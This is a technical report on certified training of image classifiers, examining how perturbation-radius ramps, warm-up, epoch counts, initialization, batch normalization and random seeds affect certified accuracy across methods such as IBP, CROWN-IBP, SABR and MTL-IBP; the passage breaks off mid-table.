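# How perturbation schedules, epoch counts, regularization and random seeds change certified training results

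## What a certified training run consists of and what it reports

Certified training trains neural networks so that a program can afterwards prove, for individual inputs, that small changes to the input will not change the network's answer. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. An ordinary classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixel values too small for a person to notice. One defence, adversarial training, attacks the network during training and trains it on the altered images. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial perturbation exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight on which an attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed, although an exhaustive search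 found an altered version, within the same limits, that the network classified as a two.

A proof closes that gap, but training for one lowers accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained one network design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 91.27% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training, but between 48% and 54%, depending on the method, after certified training against the larger of the two usual perturbation sizes.

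### Radius, clean accuracy, certified accuracy

The perturbation radius, written epsilon, is the largest change allowed to any single input value. Pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8/255 lets each colour value of each pixel change independently by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in either direction. This kind of limit is called an L-infinity bound, and the images it permits fill a box around the original. The training radius can differ from the test radius. Mao and colleagues, for example, trained at 0.2 for tests at 0.1 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

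Clean accuracy, which many papers call natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program called a verifier proves that the network's answer stays correct under every perturbation within the test radius.

Some papers report verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives 65.03% as its lowest verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best of five runs. This corresponds to a certified accuracy of 34.97%, or 3,497 of the 10,000 test images.

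Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. A failed proof does not mean that a harmful perturbation exists, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that are safe. A more thorough verifier can bring this bound closer to the true share. Mao and colleagues ran three verifiers on one CIFAR-10 network trained for radius 2/255 with MTL-IBP, a method described below. The verifier using the least computation certified 0.62% of the images, the next 23.31% and the most thorough 64.41%. Successful attacks on some of the remaining images showed that the true share was at most 67.69%. For a network trained with plain interval bounds, the same three verifiers certified 54.22%, 54.57% and 55.99%. Two certified accuracies are therefore comparable only if the verifiers were of similar strength, and this matters far more for the newer methods than for plain interval bounds.

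### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the calculation at the base of every method compared here. It passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with a network small enough for pencil and paper:

y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), with x1 and x2 each anywhere in [−1, 1].

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [−2, 2], and ReLU turns this interval into [0, 2]. Subtracting that from 2 gives [0, 2] again, which proves that y is not negative for any permitted input.

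Larger networks follow the same rule. Suppose a layer multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. If the incoming intervals have centre m and half-width r, the outgoing intervals have centre Wm + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval separately. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which makes it practical inside a training loop.

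The interval in the example above is exact, but IBP intervals are usually too wide because IBP ignores dependencies between neurons. For example, if y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) on the same inputs, each term can reach 2, so IBP gives an upper bound of 4. But the first term reaches 2 only when x2 is 1 and the second only when x2 is −1, so both can't reach 2 at once, and the true maximum of y is 2.

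A classifier ends in one score per class, and IBP gives each score an interval. The proof succeeds if the lower bound for the correct class lies above the upper bounds for all the others. To turn this into something a network can train on, Gowal and colleagues assemble the most pessimistic set of scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound, and compute the usual cross-entropy loss from them. The result is the certified loss. No permitted perturbation can produce scores worse than these, so

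worst-case loss over all permitted perturbations ≤ certified loss.

Suppose a network gives an image a score of 2 for the correct class and 1 for the only other class. The clean loss is ln(1 + e^(1−2)), about 0.31. If IBP gives the intervals [1, 3] and [0, 2] for these scores, the pessimistic scores are 1 and 2, and the certified loss is ln(1 + e^(2−1)), about 1.31. The true worst-case loss is somewhere between the two losses. The network classifies this image correctly, but IBP cannot certify it. Training that lowers the certified loss lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, though it may do so by tightening the intervals without making the network more robust.

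People were surprised that a bound as loose as IBP works at all. It seems to work because training adapts the weights to the bound. On the 8/255 network that Gowal and colleagues trained, IBP alone certified 31.56% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and a solver that needs far more computation raised this only to 32.04%. The weights fit the bound less well at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver certified 50.02%.

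Training on the certified loss alone can reduce clean accuracy too much, so Gowal and colleagues trained on kappa times the clean loss plus (1 − kappa) times the certified loss. They started kappa at 1 and lowered it to one half as training went on.

### One run, in order

For example, Shi and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 run at 8/255 that lasts 160 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Its schedule, written 1+80+79, has one epoch of warm-up, 80 of ramp and 79 of final phase.

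A training run begins by initializing the weights at random, before the first epoch. The usual initialization methods suit ordinary training but make the intervals grow very wide. One of them widens the intervals about 45-fold at a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This keeps the expected interval width constant from one layer to the next, and later work has adopted this initialization.

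The model next warms up for one epoch at radius zero on the ordinary loss, though MNIST runs usually skip this step. During the ramp, the training radius grows from zero to its target, exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp (twenty epochs here) and linearly after that. Without a gradual start, training easily diverges or gets stuck. Shi and colleagues also add two regularizers during the ramp, extra loss terms that keep the intervals tight and the neurons active. The weight on these terms starts at lambda-zero and falls to zero as the radius grows to its target.

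The final phase runs at the full training radius. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, stays at 0.0005 until epoch 120, when it drops to a fifth of its value. It drops by the same factor again at epoch 140.

Verification follows training. Shi and colleagues used IBP bounds alone. Mao and colleagues tried faster verifiers first and passed the images still unproved to MN-BaB, a program that splits the problem into cases and can in principle settle every image. They limited it to 1,000 seconds per image. Verification can take much longer than training. Their MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 10 hours to train and 75 to verify, and such long run times discourage researchers from repeating a run many times.

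Papers use "warm-up" for different phases of training. Shi and colleagues use it for the radius-zero epochs and the ramp together, 81 epochs in the example. Mao and colleagues use it for the ramp alone. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses it only for the epochs on the clean loss and calls the rest "ramp-up". This report uses "warm-up" in that last sense from here on. A reader who misinterprets a paper's "warm-up of 80 epochs" may train at radius zero for half the run.

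Several steps in this sequence involve chance, and their outcomes depend on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's pseudo-random generator. The seed determines the initial weights and the order in which the images arrive in batches. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, it also determines the random flips and crops used to augment the training images. In methods that attack the network during training, it sets the attacks' random starting points. Kaulen and colleagues point out that results can differ noticeably even with a fixed seed, because calculations on graphics processors are not fully repeatable. In the three-seed runs of Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.7 points.

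### The methods and the usual tests

Six methods recur in the comparisons. All are based on IBP, and most of the newer ones combine it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes small steps to raise the loss while staying inside the permitted box.

- IBP trains on the certified loss described above. In recent papers the name usually means the version with the initialization and regularizers of Shi and colleagues, plus batch normalization, a rescaling of each layer's values.
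- CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the inner layers and a tighter, linear kind of bound for the final output. It commonly shifts to pure IBP during the ramp.
- SABR runs PGD to find a damaging point, then propagates only a small box around that point. The SABR box ratio is the size of the small box as a fraction of the full one.
- TAPS cuts the network in two, with IBP on the first part and PGD on the second. IBP overestimates the worst case and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.
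- STAPS is TAPS started from SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP adds the IBP loss, with weight alpha, to the adversarial loss that PGD finds, with weight 1 − alpha.

With the last four methods, the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is why these networks need the computationally heavy verifiers. The certificates are no weaker, because verification happens after training and covers the full box. The letter tau stands for the MTL-IBP weight in Mao and colleagues but for the SABR box ratio in Kaulen and colleagues.

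The standard tests use five combinations of dataset and radius: MNIST at 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet at 1/255. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and somewhat larger images than the other two. Each dataset has 10,000 evaluation images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The usual network is CNN-7, which Kaulen and colleagues call the de facto standard. It has five convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 512 neurons and an output layer.

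The table gives the certified accuracies, in per cent, that Mao and colleagues collected from earlier publications before running their own experiments. The IBP row is for the version by Shi and colleagues.

| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.95 | 93.10 | 52.85 | 34.97 | 17.87 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76 | 92.98 | 53.97 | 33.38 | 17.93 |
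| SABR | 98.22 | 93.40 | 62.84 | 35.13 | 20.46 |
| TAPS | 98.39 | 93.62 | 61.56 | 35.10 | 20.82 |
| STAPS | 98.37 | 93.51 | 62.98 | 34.65 | 22.16 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38 | 93.62 | 63.24 | 35.44 | 26.09 |

Some of these gaps are large. MTL-IBP leads IBP by more than ten points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and it leads the next-best method on TinyImageNet by almost four. Most gaps are small, however. On MNIST, all six methods are within two thirds of a point of one another at either radius. On CIFAR-10, five of the six are within 0.8 points of one another at 8/255, and the top three are within 0.4 points at 2/255.

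The runs behind such figures can differ in much besides the method. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models (2019)* describes IBP training as sensitive to the schedules for kappa and the radius, and notes that finding a good schedule for each new data set takes extensive experiments. If a different ramp, a longer run, another regularization weight or another seed can move certified accuracy by half a point, then a half-point lead may have little to do with the method.

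## Setting the warm-up and the ramp of the perturbation radius

Training at the full radius from the first batch can fail even on an easy task. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer networks to tell the handwritten digits 2 and 5 apart, keeping the radius fixed for all 70 epochs. At a radius of 0.04, well below the 0.1 and 0.3 used in the usual MNIST tests, the error on the training images stayed far from zero, even with 80,000 neurons in the hidden layer. At larger radii, the error ended up close to 50%, no better than guessing.

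Deeper networks have the same trouble. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, partly because training on IBP bounds alone frequently diverges. They attribute this to IBP intervals being very loose in a network with random weights or only ordinary training. The ramp gives the network time to learn weights that make the intervals tight. How much time it needs depends on how wide the intervals are at the start and on how training narrows them.

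### How fast the intervals widen

Shi and colleagues worked out how much the average interval grows at each layer of an untrained network. Suppose each neuron in a layer has n inputs, and the weights are random, with positive and negative values equally likely. The width of an outgoing interval is the sum of the n incoming widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. On average this comes to

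n · E|W| · (average incoming width),

where E|W| is the average absolute weight.

The incoming intervals have just passed through a ReLU, which halves their average width. To see why, take an interval of width D centred at c. Since the weights are symmetric around zero, an interval of the same width centred at −c is equally likely. If neither interval contains zero, the upper one passes through unchanged and the lower one shrinks to the single value 0. If both contain zero, the ReLU keeps D/2 + c of one and D/2 − c of the other. Either way, the pair keeps D out of a total of 2D. From one layer to the next, the average width before the ReLU therefore grows by a factor of

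(n/2) · E|W|.

Xavier initialization, a common default for ordinary training, has a factor of √n/4 in the version that Shi and colleagues used. This corresponds to weights distributed uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, whose average absolute value is 1/(2√n). For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, with 3 × 3 filters, the factors are as follows.

| Layer | Inputs per neuron (n) | Growth in width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (convolution) | 64 × 9 = 576 | 6.00 |
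| 3 (convolution) | 64 × 9 = 576 | 6.00 |
| 4 (convolution) | 128 × 9 = 1,152 | 8.48 |
| 5 (convolution) | 128 × 9 = 1,152 | 8.48 |
| 6 (512 hidden neurons) | 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 | 45.25 |

The table leaves out the first layer because its inputs are pixels, which have not been through a ReLU. The five factors multiply to about 117,000, so an interval 0.001 wide after the first layer is, on average, about 117 wide after the sixth.

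Intervals of that size make the certified loss nearly useless as a guide. If the pessimistic score of the correct class is 100 below that of another class, the loss is about 100, whether or not the network classifies the unaltered image correctly. Starting with a small radius avoids this because the interval widths shrink roughly in proportion to the radius, which keeps the pessimistic scores close to the real ones. The weights can then adapt as the radius grows. Zhang and colleagues tracked this in one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. Early in the ramp, the CROWN-IBP bounds were far tighter than the IBP bounds on the same weights, but by the end the difference was close to zero. Shi and colleagues describe a long ramp as a kind of search for better initial weights that takes a lot of computation.

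Starting with even wider intervals lowers the final certified accuracy somewhat, despite the ramp. Kaiming initialization, another common choice, widens the intervals about 2.4 times as much as Xavier at every layer. When Shi and colleagues trained plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the 1+80+79 schedule, switching only the initialization from Xavier to Kaiming lowered certified accuracy from 32.99% to 31.93%, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points.

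### What the convergence theorem covers

Wang and colleagues proved that IBP training succeeds at small radii for a two-layer ReLU network that sorts inputs into two classes. They trained only the first layer, using gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the radius is small enough and the hidden layer wide enough, then with high probability training reaches zero certified error on the training set, meaning IBP can prove every training example robust.

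"Small enough" is very strict. With N training images of d input values each, the radius must stay below a limit proportional to

δ²λ² / (d^2.5 · N³),

where δ is the accepted probability of failure and λ is a positive number that depends on the training data and gets smaller when the examples are hard to tell apart. (Rearranging the inequality near the end of the proof gives N⁴ instead of N³, which would make the limit stricter still.) For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, the denominator is about 1.7 × 10^19. The theorem leaves the constant in front unspecified, but the radii it covers are almost certainly far below any that people test.

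The proof also suggests why a wider network doesn't help at larger radii. Extra neurons make convergence easier to prove in ordinary training, but in IBP training they also loosen the output bound. The proof's estimate of the initial certified loss contains a term proportional to the radius times d√m, where m is the number of hidden neurons. This is the two-layer version of the widening of the bounds in CNN-7. As the radius approaches the limit, the required width grows without bound, and past the limit the proof gives no guarantee for any width. This is consistent with the failure at 0.04 with 80,000 neurons, though it doesn't prove that training must fail past the limit.

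Wang and colleagues kept the radius fixed in both the theorem and the experiments, and left ramps and deeper networks to future work. The theorem covers only training error, so it implies nothing about certified accuracy on test images. It gives some support for starting with a small radius, but the only evidence on how fast to raise it comes from experiments.

### Neurons that switch off for good

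Training can narrow the intervals in an unhelpful way by making ReLU neurons inactive. A neuron is inactive if its upper bound before the ReLU is at or below zero. Its output is then exactly 0 for every permitted perturbation, so its interval has no width. An active neuron, whose lower bound is at or above zero, passes on its whole interval, while an unstable neuron, whose bounds lie on either side of zero, passes on only the positive part. Making neurons inactive is therefore an easy way to lower the certified loss, but an inactive neuron doesn't help tell the classes apart, and no gradient flows back through it to reactivate it.

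Shi and colleagues found that in 160-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without batch normalization, 90.57% of the neurons in CNN-7 ended up inactive and 7.37% active. Under plain IBP, they also found more inactive neurons with a shorter ramp than with a longer one. They did not test why. A likely reason is that switching a neuron off takes less training than finding weights that keep it useful with a tight interval, so more neurons are switched off when the radius rises quickly.

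CROWN-IBP has less of this problem because its linear bounds are exact for both active and inactive neurons. Shi and colleagues found that about 19% of the neurons in a CROWN-IBP network were active, without a regularizer to encourage this. A ramp that is too short for IBP may therefore be long enough for another method.

### Starting with tighter intervals

The growth formula suggests a remedy, which is to choose initial weights that make the factor exactly 1. For a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Setting (n/2) · σ√(2/π) = 1 gives

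σ = √(2π)/n,

the IBP initialization described earlier. At the sixth layer of CNN-7, σ is about 0.00008, roughly a fortieth of the standard deviation under Xavier.

Such small weights keep the interval widths constant, but they also shrink the ordinary signal. By Shi and colleagues' formula, each layer multiplies the variance of a neuron's value by π/n, so for n = 576 the variance falls by a factor of about 180. Early in the ramp, when certified training is still close to ordinary training, a signal this weak can hinder learning.

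Batch normalization restores the scale by shifting and rescaling each layer's values to a stable mean and variance, which Shi and colleagues compute from unperturbed images. The shift also centres the intervals around zero, so fewer of them lie wholly below it. Earlier certified networks had batch normalization after some layers or none, and Shi's group added it to all the hidden layers. In their 160-epoch runs, this raised the share of active neurons from 7.37% to 21.30% and certified accuracy from 30.09% to 34.42%. Shifting alone and rescaling alone each gave a little under half of the improvement in certified accuracy.

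Batch normalization partly undoes the effect of IBP initialization, since dividing by a small standard deviation widens the intervals again. Shi and colleagues measured the logarithm of the ratio between the interval widths at the last layer and at the input. Some of the benefit remained in the first epoch, when the value was 16.29 without IBP initialization and 11.56 with it, but within a few epochs the two values differed by less than one.

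To separate the effects of the parts of their method, they trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with different parts switched on. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Parts in use | 1+20+49 | 1+80+79 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.82 ± 0.18 | 30.57 ± 0.28 |
| Batch normalization after convolutions only | 28.88 ± 0.42 | 30.79 ± 0.30 |
| Full batch normalization | 30.12 ± 0.10 | 32.99 ± 0.29 |
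| Full batch normalization, IBP initialization | 30.40 ± 0.35 | 32.37 ± 0.34 |
| Full batch normalization, both regularizers | 30.71 ± 0.28 | 33.66 ± 0.38 |
| All of them | 31.19 ± 0.24 | 34.42 ± 0.32 |

With the longer schedule, normalizing the one hidden layer after the convolutions adds 2.2 points. That is a large effect for a detail that could easily differ between two papers that both call their network CNN-7. IBP initialization alone makes no clear difference and may even do harm, but it adds about three quarters of a point when combined with the regularizers, which keep the intervals tight after the start of training.

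These changes made much shorter ramps practical. Zhang and colleagues used 320 epochs of warm-up and 1,600 of ramp to reach a certified accuracy of 33.06% at 8/255 with CROWN-IBP. Shi and colleagues averaged 34.42% with one epoch of warm-up and 80 of ramp, on a somewhat different network. But the changes do not seem to replace the ramp, since together they add 3.9 points with the 80-epoch ramp and only 1.4 with the 20-epoch ramp. The shorter schedule also has fewer epochs overall, so we can't tell from the table how much of this difference is due to the ramp.

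### The shape of the ramp

Let R be the length of the ramp in epochs, t the number of epochs since it began, and ε_train the training radius at its end. Early work, including that of Gowal and colleagues, used a linear ramp:

ε(t) = ε_train · t/R.

The radius usually rises a little with every batch, so t takes fractional values too. Most recent work uses the smoothed ramp described earlier, with its exponential first quarter. A formula with this shape is

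ε(t) = ε_q · (e^(kt) − 1) / (e^(kR/4) − 1) for t up to R/4,

ε(t) = ε_q + (ε_train − ε_q) · (t − R/4) / (3R/4) from then on,

where ε_q is the radius at the quarter mark and k sets how sharply the curve bends. Shi and colleagues took their ramp from a scheduler in the auto_LiRPA software library, and anyone who reimplements it should copy the constants from the code.

In an 80-epoch ramp to 8/255, the linear version reaches 1/255 after ten epochs and 2/255 after twenty. If the smoothed version has reached only 0.5/255 after twenty epochs, it must cover the remaining 7.5/255 in sixty, so its straight part is a quarter steeper than the linear ramp. With a twenty-epoch start, the straight part can never be more than a third steeper. The smoothed ramp therefore increases the radius more slowly at the start, when the intervals are loosest, and slightly faster later.

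Kaulen and colleagues write that the smoothed ramp makes training more stable and gives better results, but their search used only that shape, so it does not measure the difference from other shapes.

The ramp's shape and length also affect regularization. The weight on the regularizers of Shi and colleagues is λ₀(1 − ε/ε_train), so a slow start keeps them near full strength for longer. If one method trains at 1.5 times the test radius and another trains at the test radius, the same R makes the first method's radius grow 1.5 times as fast.

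### Lowering kappa and beta

Many runs change the loss during the ramp as well as the radius. With kappa as the weight of the clean loss, Zhang and colleagues used

κ(t) = κ_start + (κ_end − κ_start) · t/R.

They compared runs in which kappa fell from 1 to 0 with runs in which it was 0 throughout. Both end with the same loss function, so the comparison isolates the effect of lowering kappa gradually. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for their largest network.

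| Method and test | Kappa 0 throughout | Kappa from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, MNIST 0.3 | 90.24 | 91.27 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 44.79 | 44.81 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10 8/255 | 28.78 | 29.19 |
| CROWN-IBP, MNIST 0.3 | 92.35 | 92.97 |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 53.97 | 53.57 |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10 8/255 | 33.06 | 32.24 |

The transition improved IBP by up to one percentage point, while CROWN-IBP did better with it on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from one network, so the smaller differences may be noise. The pattern would make sense, though, since CROWN-IBP starts with tighter bounds and relies less on the clean loss to stabilize training.

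CROWN-IBP has a transition of its own. For each wrong class, the method needs a lower bound on the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds that class's score. It mixes two such bounds:

β · (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound).

Both bounds are valid, so any mixture of them with β between 0 and 1 is also valid. Zhang and colleagues normally lowered β from 1 to 0 during the ramp. The linear bounds stabilize training in the early epochs, but at large radii, training on them tends to keep the weights too small for good accuracy. This is less of a problem at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and they kept β at 1 in that setting.

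The choice of beta can matter far more than the choice of kappa. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Shi and colleagues report 51.72% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP with the usual shift to IBP, and 56.39% for a version that keeps the linear bounds to the end. But reaching 56.39% required computing one bound per class. With loss fusion, which saves much computation by bounding the loss directly, the version without the shift reached only 39.56%. If a paper reports a CROWN-IBP baseline without stating beta and whether it used loss fusion, readers can't tell which of these setups it used, and their results differ by up to almost 17 points.

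Some later work dropped these transitions. Shi and colleagues trained on the certified loss alone, without kappa. Kaulen and colleagues report that Mao and colleagues did the same. They also report that both groups kept beta at 1, although Shi's group describes gradually shifting to IBP in its main CROWN-IBP runs.

Kaulen and colleagues consider dropping kappa a mistake. They tuned every method with an automated search, then estimated how much of the variation in predicted accuracy each setting explained. The kappa settings ranked among the most important for IBP and CROWN-IBP on every test, and they call the transition crucial. For beta, the search found much the same values as Zhang's group had chosen by hand. In the configurations they list for CIFAR-10, beta ends between 0.87 and 1 at 2/255, and between 0 and 0.06 at 8/255.

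Their evidence for kappa supports a slightly different conclusion from the one they draw. The search set the final kappa as a fraction of the starting value. The "end kappa" in their lists is probably this fraction, since it sometimes exceeds the starting value. If so, kappa keeps at least 60% of its starting value in every IBP and CROWN-IBP configuration they list. For IBP at 8/255, it starts between 0.70 and 0.96 and ends between 0.46 and 0.72. These networks therefore train on a substantial share of clean loss until the end, which may well explain their high clean accuracy. But this is not evidence that a falling kappa beats a constant one of the same average size, because none of these experiments compared the two.

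### How much the length of the ramp matters

Zhang and colleagues varied the ramp from 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST, with 18 small or medium-sized networks, and from 30 to 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 17. CROWN-IBP did better than IBP at every length. When the ramp was short, IBP with kappa at 0 did not converge reliably on all the networks. Even with the standard 120-epoch ramp at 8/255, one of eight medium-sized networks trained with IBP and a final kappa of 0.5 reached a certified accuracy of only 2.07%, compared with a median of 24.41%.

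On MNIST at small radii, shorter ramps gave better results. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, which prevents overfitting. Overfitting did occur in one of their CROWN-IBP networks, trained at 0.1, which left only 0.01% of the training images uncertified but 5.63% of the test images. The ramp length probably affected overfitting through the learning rate, which halved every ten epochs after the ramp ended. In a 100-epoch run with one epoch of warm-up, a 10-epoch ramp leaves time for eight halvings and a 60-epoch ramp for three, so with the shorter ramp, training nearly stops long before the end. Because these tests changed the ramp and the learning rate together, a fair test of the ramp would have to hold the learning rate fixed.

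The same group also found that a schedule can help one method and hurt another. For MNIST at a training radius of 0.4, they compared the schedule of Gowal and colleagues, with about 3 epochs of warm-up and 17 of ramp in a run of 100, with a longer one that had 10 epochs of warm-up and 50 of ramp in a run of 200. The longer run also used a larger batch and a lower learning rate. With it, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy at 0.4 rose from 87.16% to 87.94%, but IBP got worse by about one to two points in all settings. Using the longer schedule for both methods would have widened CROWN-IBP's advantage by about one to two points. Zhang's group instead used the older schedule for IBP and the new one for CROWN-IBP.

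Shi and colleagues ran the cleanest test of ramp length, training on TinyImageNet with schedules of 1+10+69 and 1+20+59 epochs. Both schedules last 80 epochs, and the learning rate drops at the same epochs in each. "Improved IBP" in the table means IBP with their initialization and regularizers. All the networks use full batch normalization, and the table gives certified accuracies in per cent, apparently from single runs.

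| Network | Method | 10-epoch ramp | 20-epoch ramp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | Plain IBP | 17.08 | 17.16 | +0.08 |
| CNN-7 | CROWN-IBP | 17.19 | 16.65 | −0.54 |
| CNN-7 | Improved IBP | 17.55 | 17.64 | +0.09 |
| Wide-ResNet | Plain IBP | 17.00 | 16.83 | −0.17 |
| Wide-ResNet | CROWN-IBP | 16.35 | 16.92 | +0.57 |
| Wide-ResNet | Improved IBP | 17.51 | 17.25 | −0.26 |
| ResNeXt | Plain IBP | 12.85 | 12.90 | +0.05 |
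| ResNeXt | CROWN-IBP | 10.89 | 13.57 | +2.68 |
| ResNeXt | Improved IBP | 14.23 | 14.22 | −0.01 |

Doubling the ramp changed the certified accuracy of plain IBP and improved IBP by less than 0.3 points, with no consistent direction. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy changed by more than half a point on every network, and by 2.7 points on ResNeXt, where the short ramp may have failed. Doubling the ramp reversed the order of plain IBP and CROWN-IBP on all three networks, but improved IBP came first on each network with both ramps.

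Clean accuracy responded more consistently, rising with the longer ramp in all six pairs of IBP runs, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. This is expected, because when the total number of epochs is fixed, a longer ramp means more epochs at small radii, where the certified loss is close to the clean loss. Someone who looks only at certified accuracy could miss that the ramp has changed the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

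Ten and twenty epochs are both short, and newer methods may need a different length. Kaulen and colleagues searched over ramps from 10 epochs to three quarters of the run. For each method and test, they list two or three of the best configurations, ranging from high clean accuracy to high certified accuracy. The ramps in these configurations had the following lengths in epochs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 2/255 (160 epochs in total) | CIFAR-10 8/255 (260 in total) | TinyImageNet 1/255 (160 in total) |
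|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67–89 | 129–163 | 51–80 |
| CROWN-IBP | 54–74 | 111–162 | 59–65 |
| SABR | 104–108 | 102–147 | 25–44 |
| MTL-IBP | 74–83 | 111–160 | 86–87 |

SABR's ramp takes up about two thirds of the run on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but only between a sixth and a little over a quarter on TinyImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR benefited from longer ramps than in earlier work on CIFAR-10 and from shorter ones on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP's ramp takes up roughly half the run on both. If a benchmark gave every method an 80-epoch ramp on these two tests, the ramp would therefore be close to the length selected for MTL-IBP, but shorter than the one selected for SABR on CIFAR-10 and longer than the one selected for it on TinyImageNet.

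These lengths are weaker evidence than they appear, because the search changed the ramp together with the learning rate, the optimizer, the training radius and several other settings. Another ramp might work as well if the other settings were retuned for it. The narrow ranges also do not show that the best lengths are known precisely. The two MTL-IBP configurations for TinyImageNet are nearly identical in every setting, which suggests that the search refined one good configuration rather than reaching 86 epochs twice independently.

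Researchers have studied the warm-up even less. Recent papers before the search by Kaulen and colleagues used at most one warm-up epoch, while that search allowed up to five. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the listed configurations use four or five, and Kaulen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement over earlier results to the longer warm-up. Both MTL-IBP configurations on TinyImageNet use five. Since five was the search's upper limit, the best warm-up for MTL-IBP may be longer. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two of the three MTL-IBP configurations use no warm-up.

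## Setting the number of training epochs

A longer ramp requires either a shorter final phase or more epochs in total. The usual total on CIFAR-10 has varied twentyfold since 2018.

### How the usual total fell and partly rose again

Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs, as did Zhang and colleagues with CROWN-IBP. Xu and colleagues (2020), who introduced loss fusion, used 2,000 epochs, the first 900 for warm-up and ramp. A year later, Shi and colleagues needed only 160. De Palma and colleagues (2024), who introduced MTL-IBP, kept 160 epochs at 2/255 but trained for 260 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues used the same totals. Mao and colleagues shortened some of De Palma's schedules to save computation, using 160 and 240 epochs.

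The table gives the totals for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the certified accuracy, in per cent, that each bought.

| Year | Method | Total epochs | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | 3,200 | 31.56 |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | 3,200 | 33.06 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 33.38 |
| 2021 | Improved IBP | 160 | 34.97 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 260 | 35.44 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP | 240 | 35.41 |
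| 2026 | MTL-IBP | 260 | 35.27 |

The rows differ in network, verifier and much else, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of epochs. Epoch counts changed similarly on other datasets. On TinyImageNet they fell from 800 to 80 and then rose to 160, and on MNIST they fell from 100 or 200 to 70, where they have stayed.

Epoch counts fell mainly to save compute. Shi and colleagues estimate that the 3,200-epoch IBP run took 45 GPU-hours, the 3,200-epoch CROWN-IBP run 101, and the 2,000-epoch run with loss fusion 58. Their own 160-epoch run took 2.6. The changes described earlier made such a short run possible. With full batch normalization alone, plain IBP beat the 2018 result after 160 epochs.

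The evidence for raising the number of epochs again is weaker. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Kaulen and colleagues varied the total when they tuned their methods. Improved IBP averaged 34.42% certified accuracy after 160 epochs in Shi's runs and 34.99% after 240 in Mao's. But Mao's group used a much stronger verifier, and on the 2018 IBP network a stronger verifier alone added about half a point, so the extra 80 epochs may have contributed almost nothing.

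### From 70 epochs to 160

Shi and colleagues provide a much better comparison. They trained three networks with three methods at 8/255, using schedules of 1+20+49 and 1+80+79 epochs. All the networks had full batch normalization. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs for CNN-7 and three for the others.

| Network | Method | Certified, 70 epochs | Certified, 160 epochs | Gain in certified | Gain in clean |
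|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | Plain IBP | 30.12 | 32.99 | +2.87 | +4.92 |
| CNN-7 | CROWN-IBP | 28.71 | 30.33 | +1.62 | +4.43 |
| CNN-7 | Improved IBP | 31.19 | 34.42 | +3.23 | +4.92 |
| Wide-ResNet | Plain IBP | 30.23 | 32.55 | +2.32 | +4.54 |
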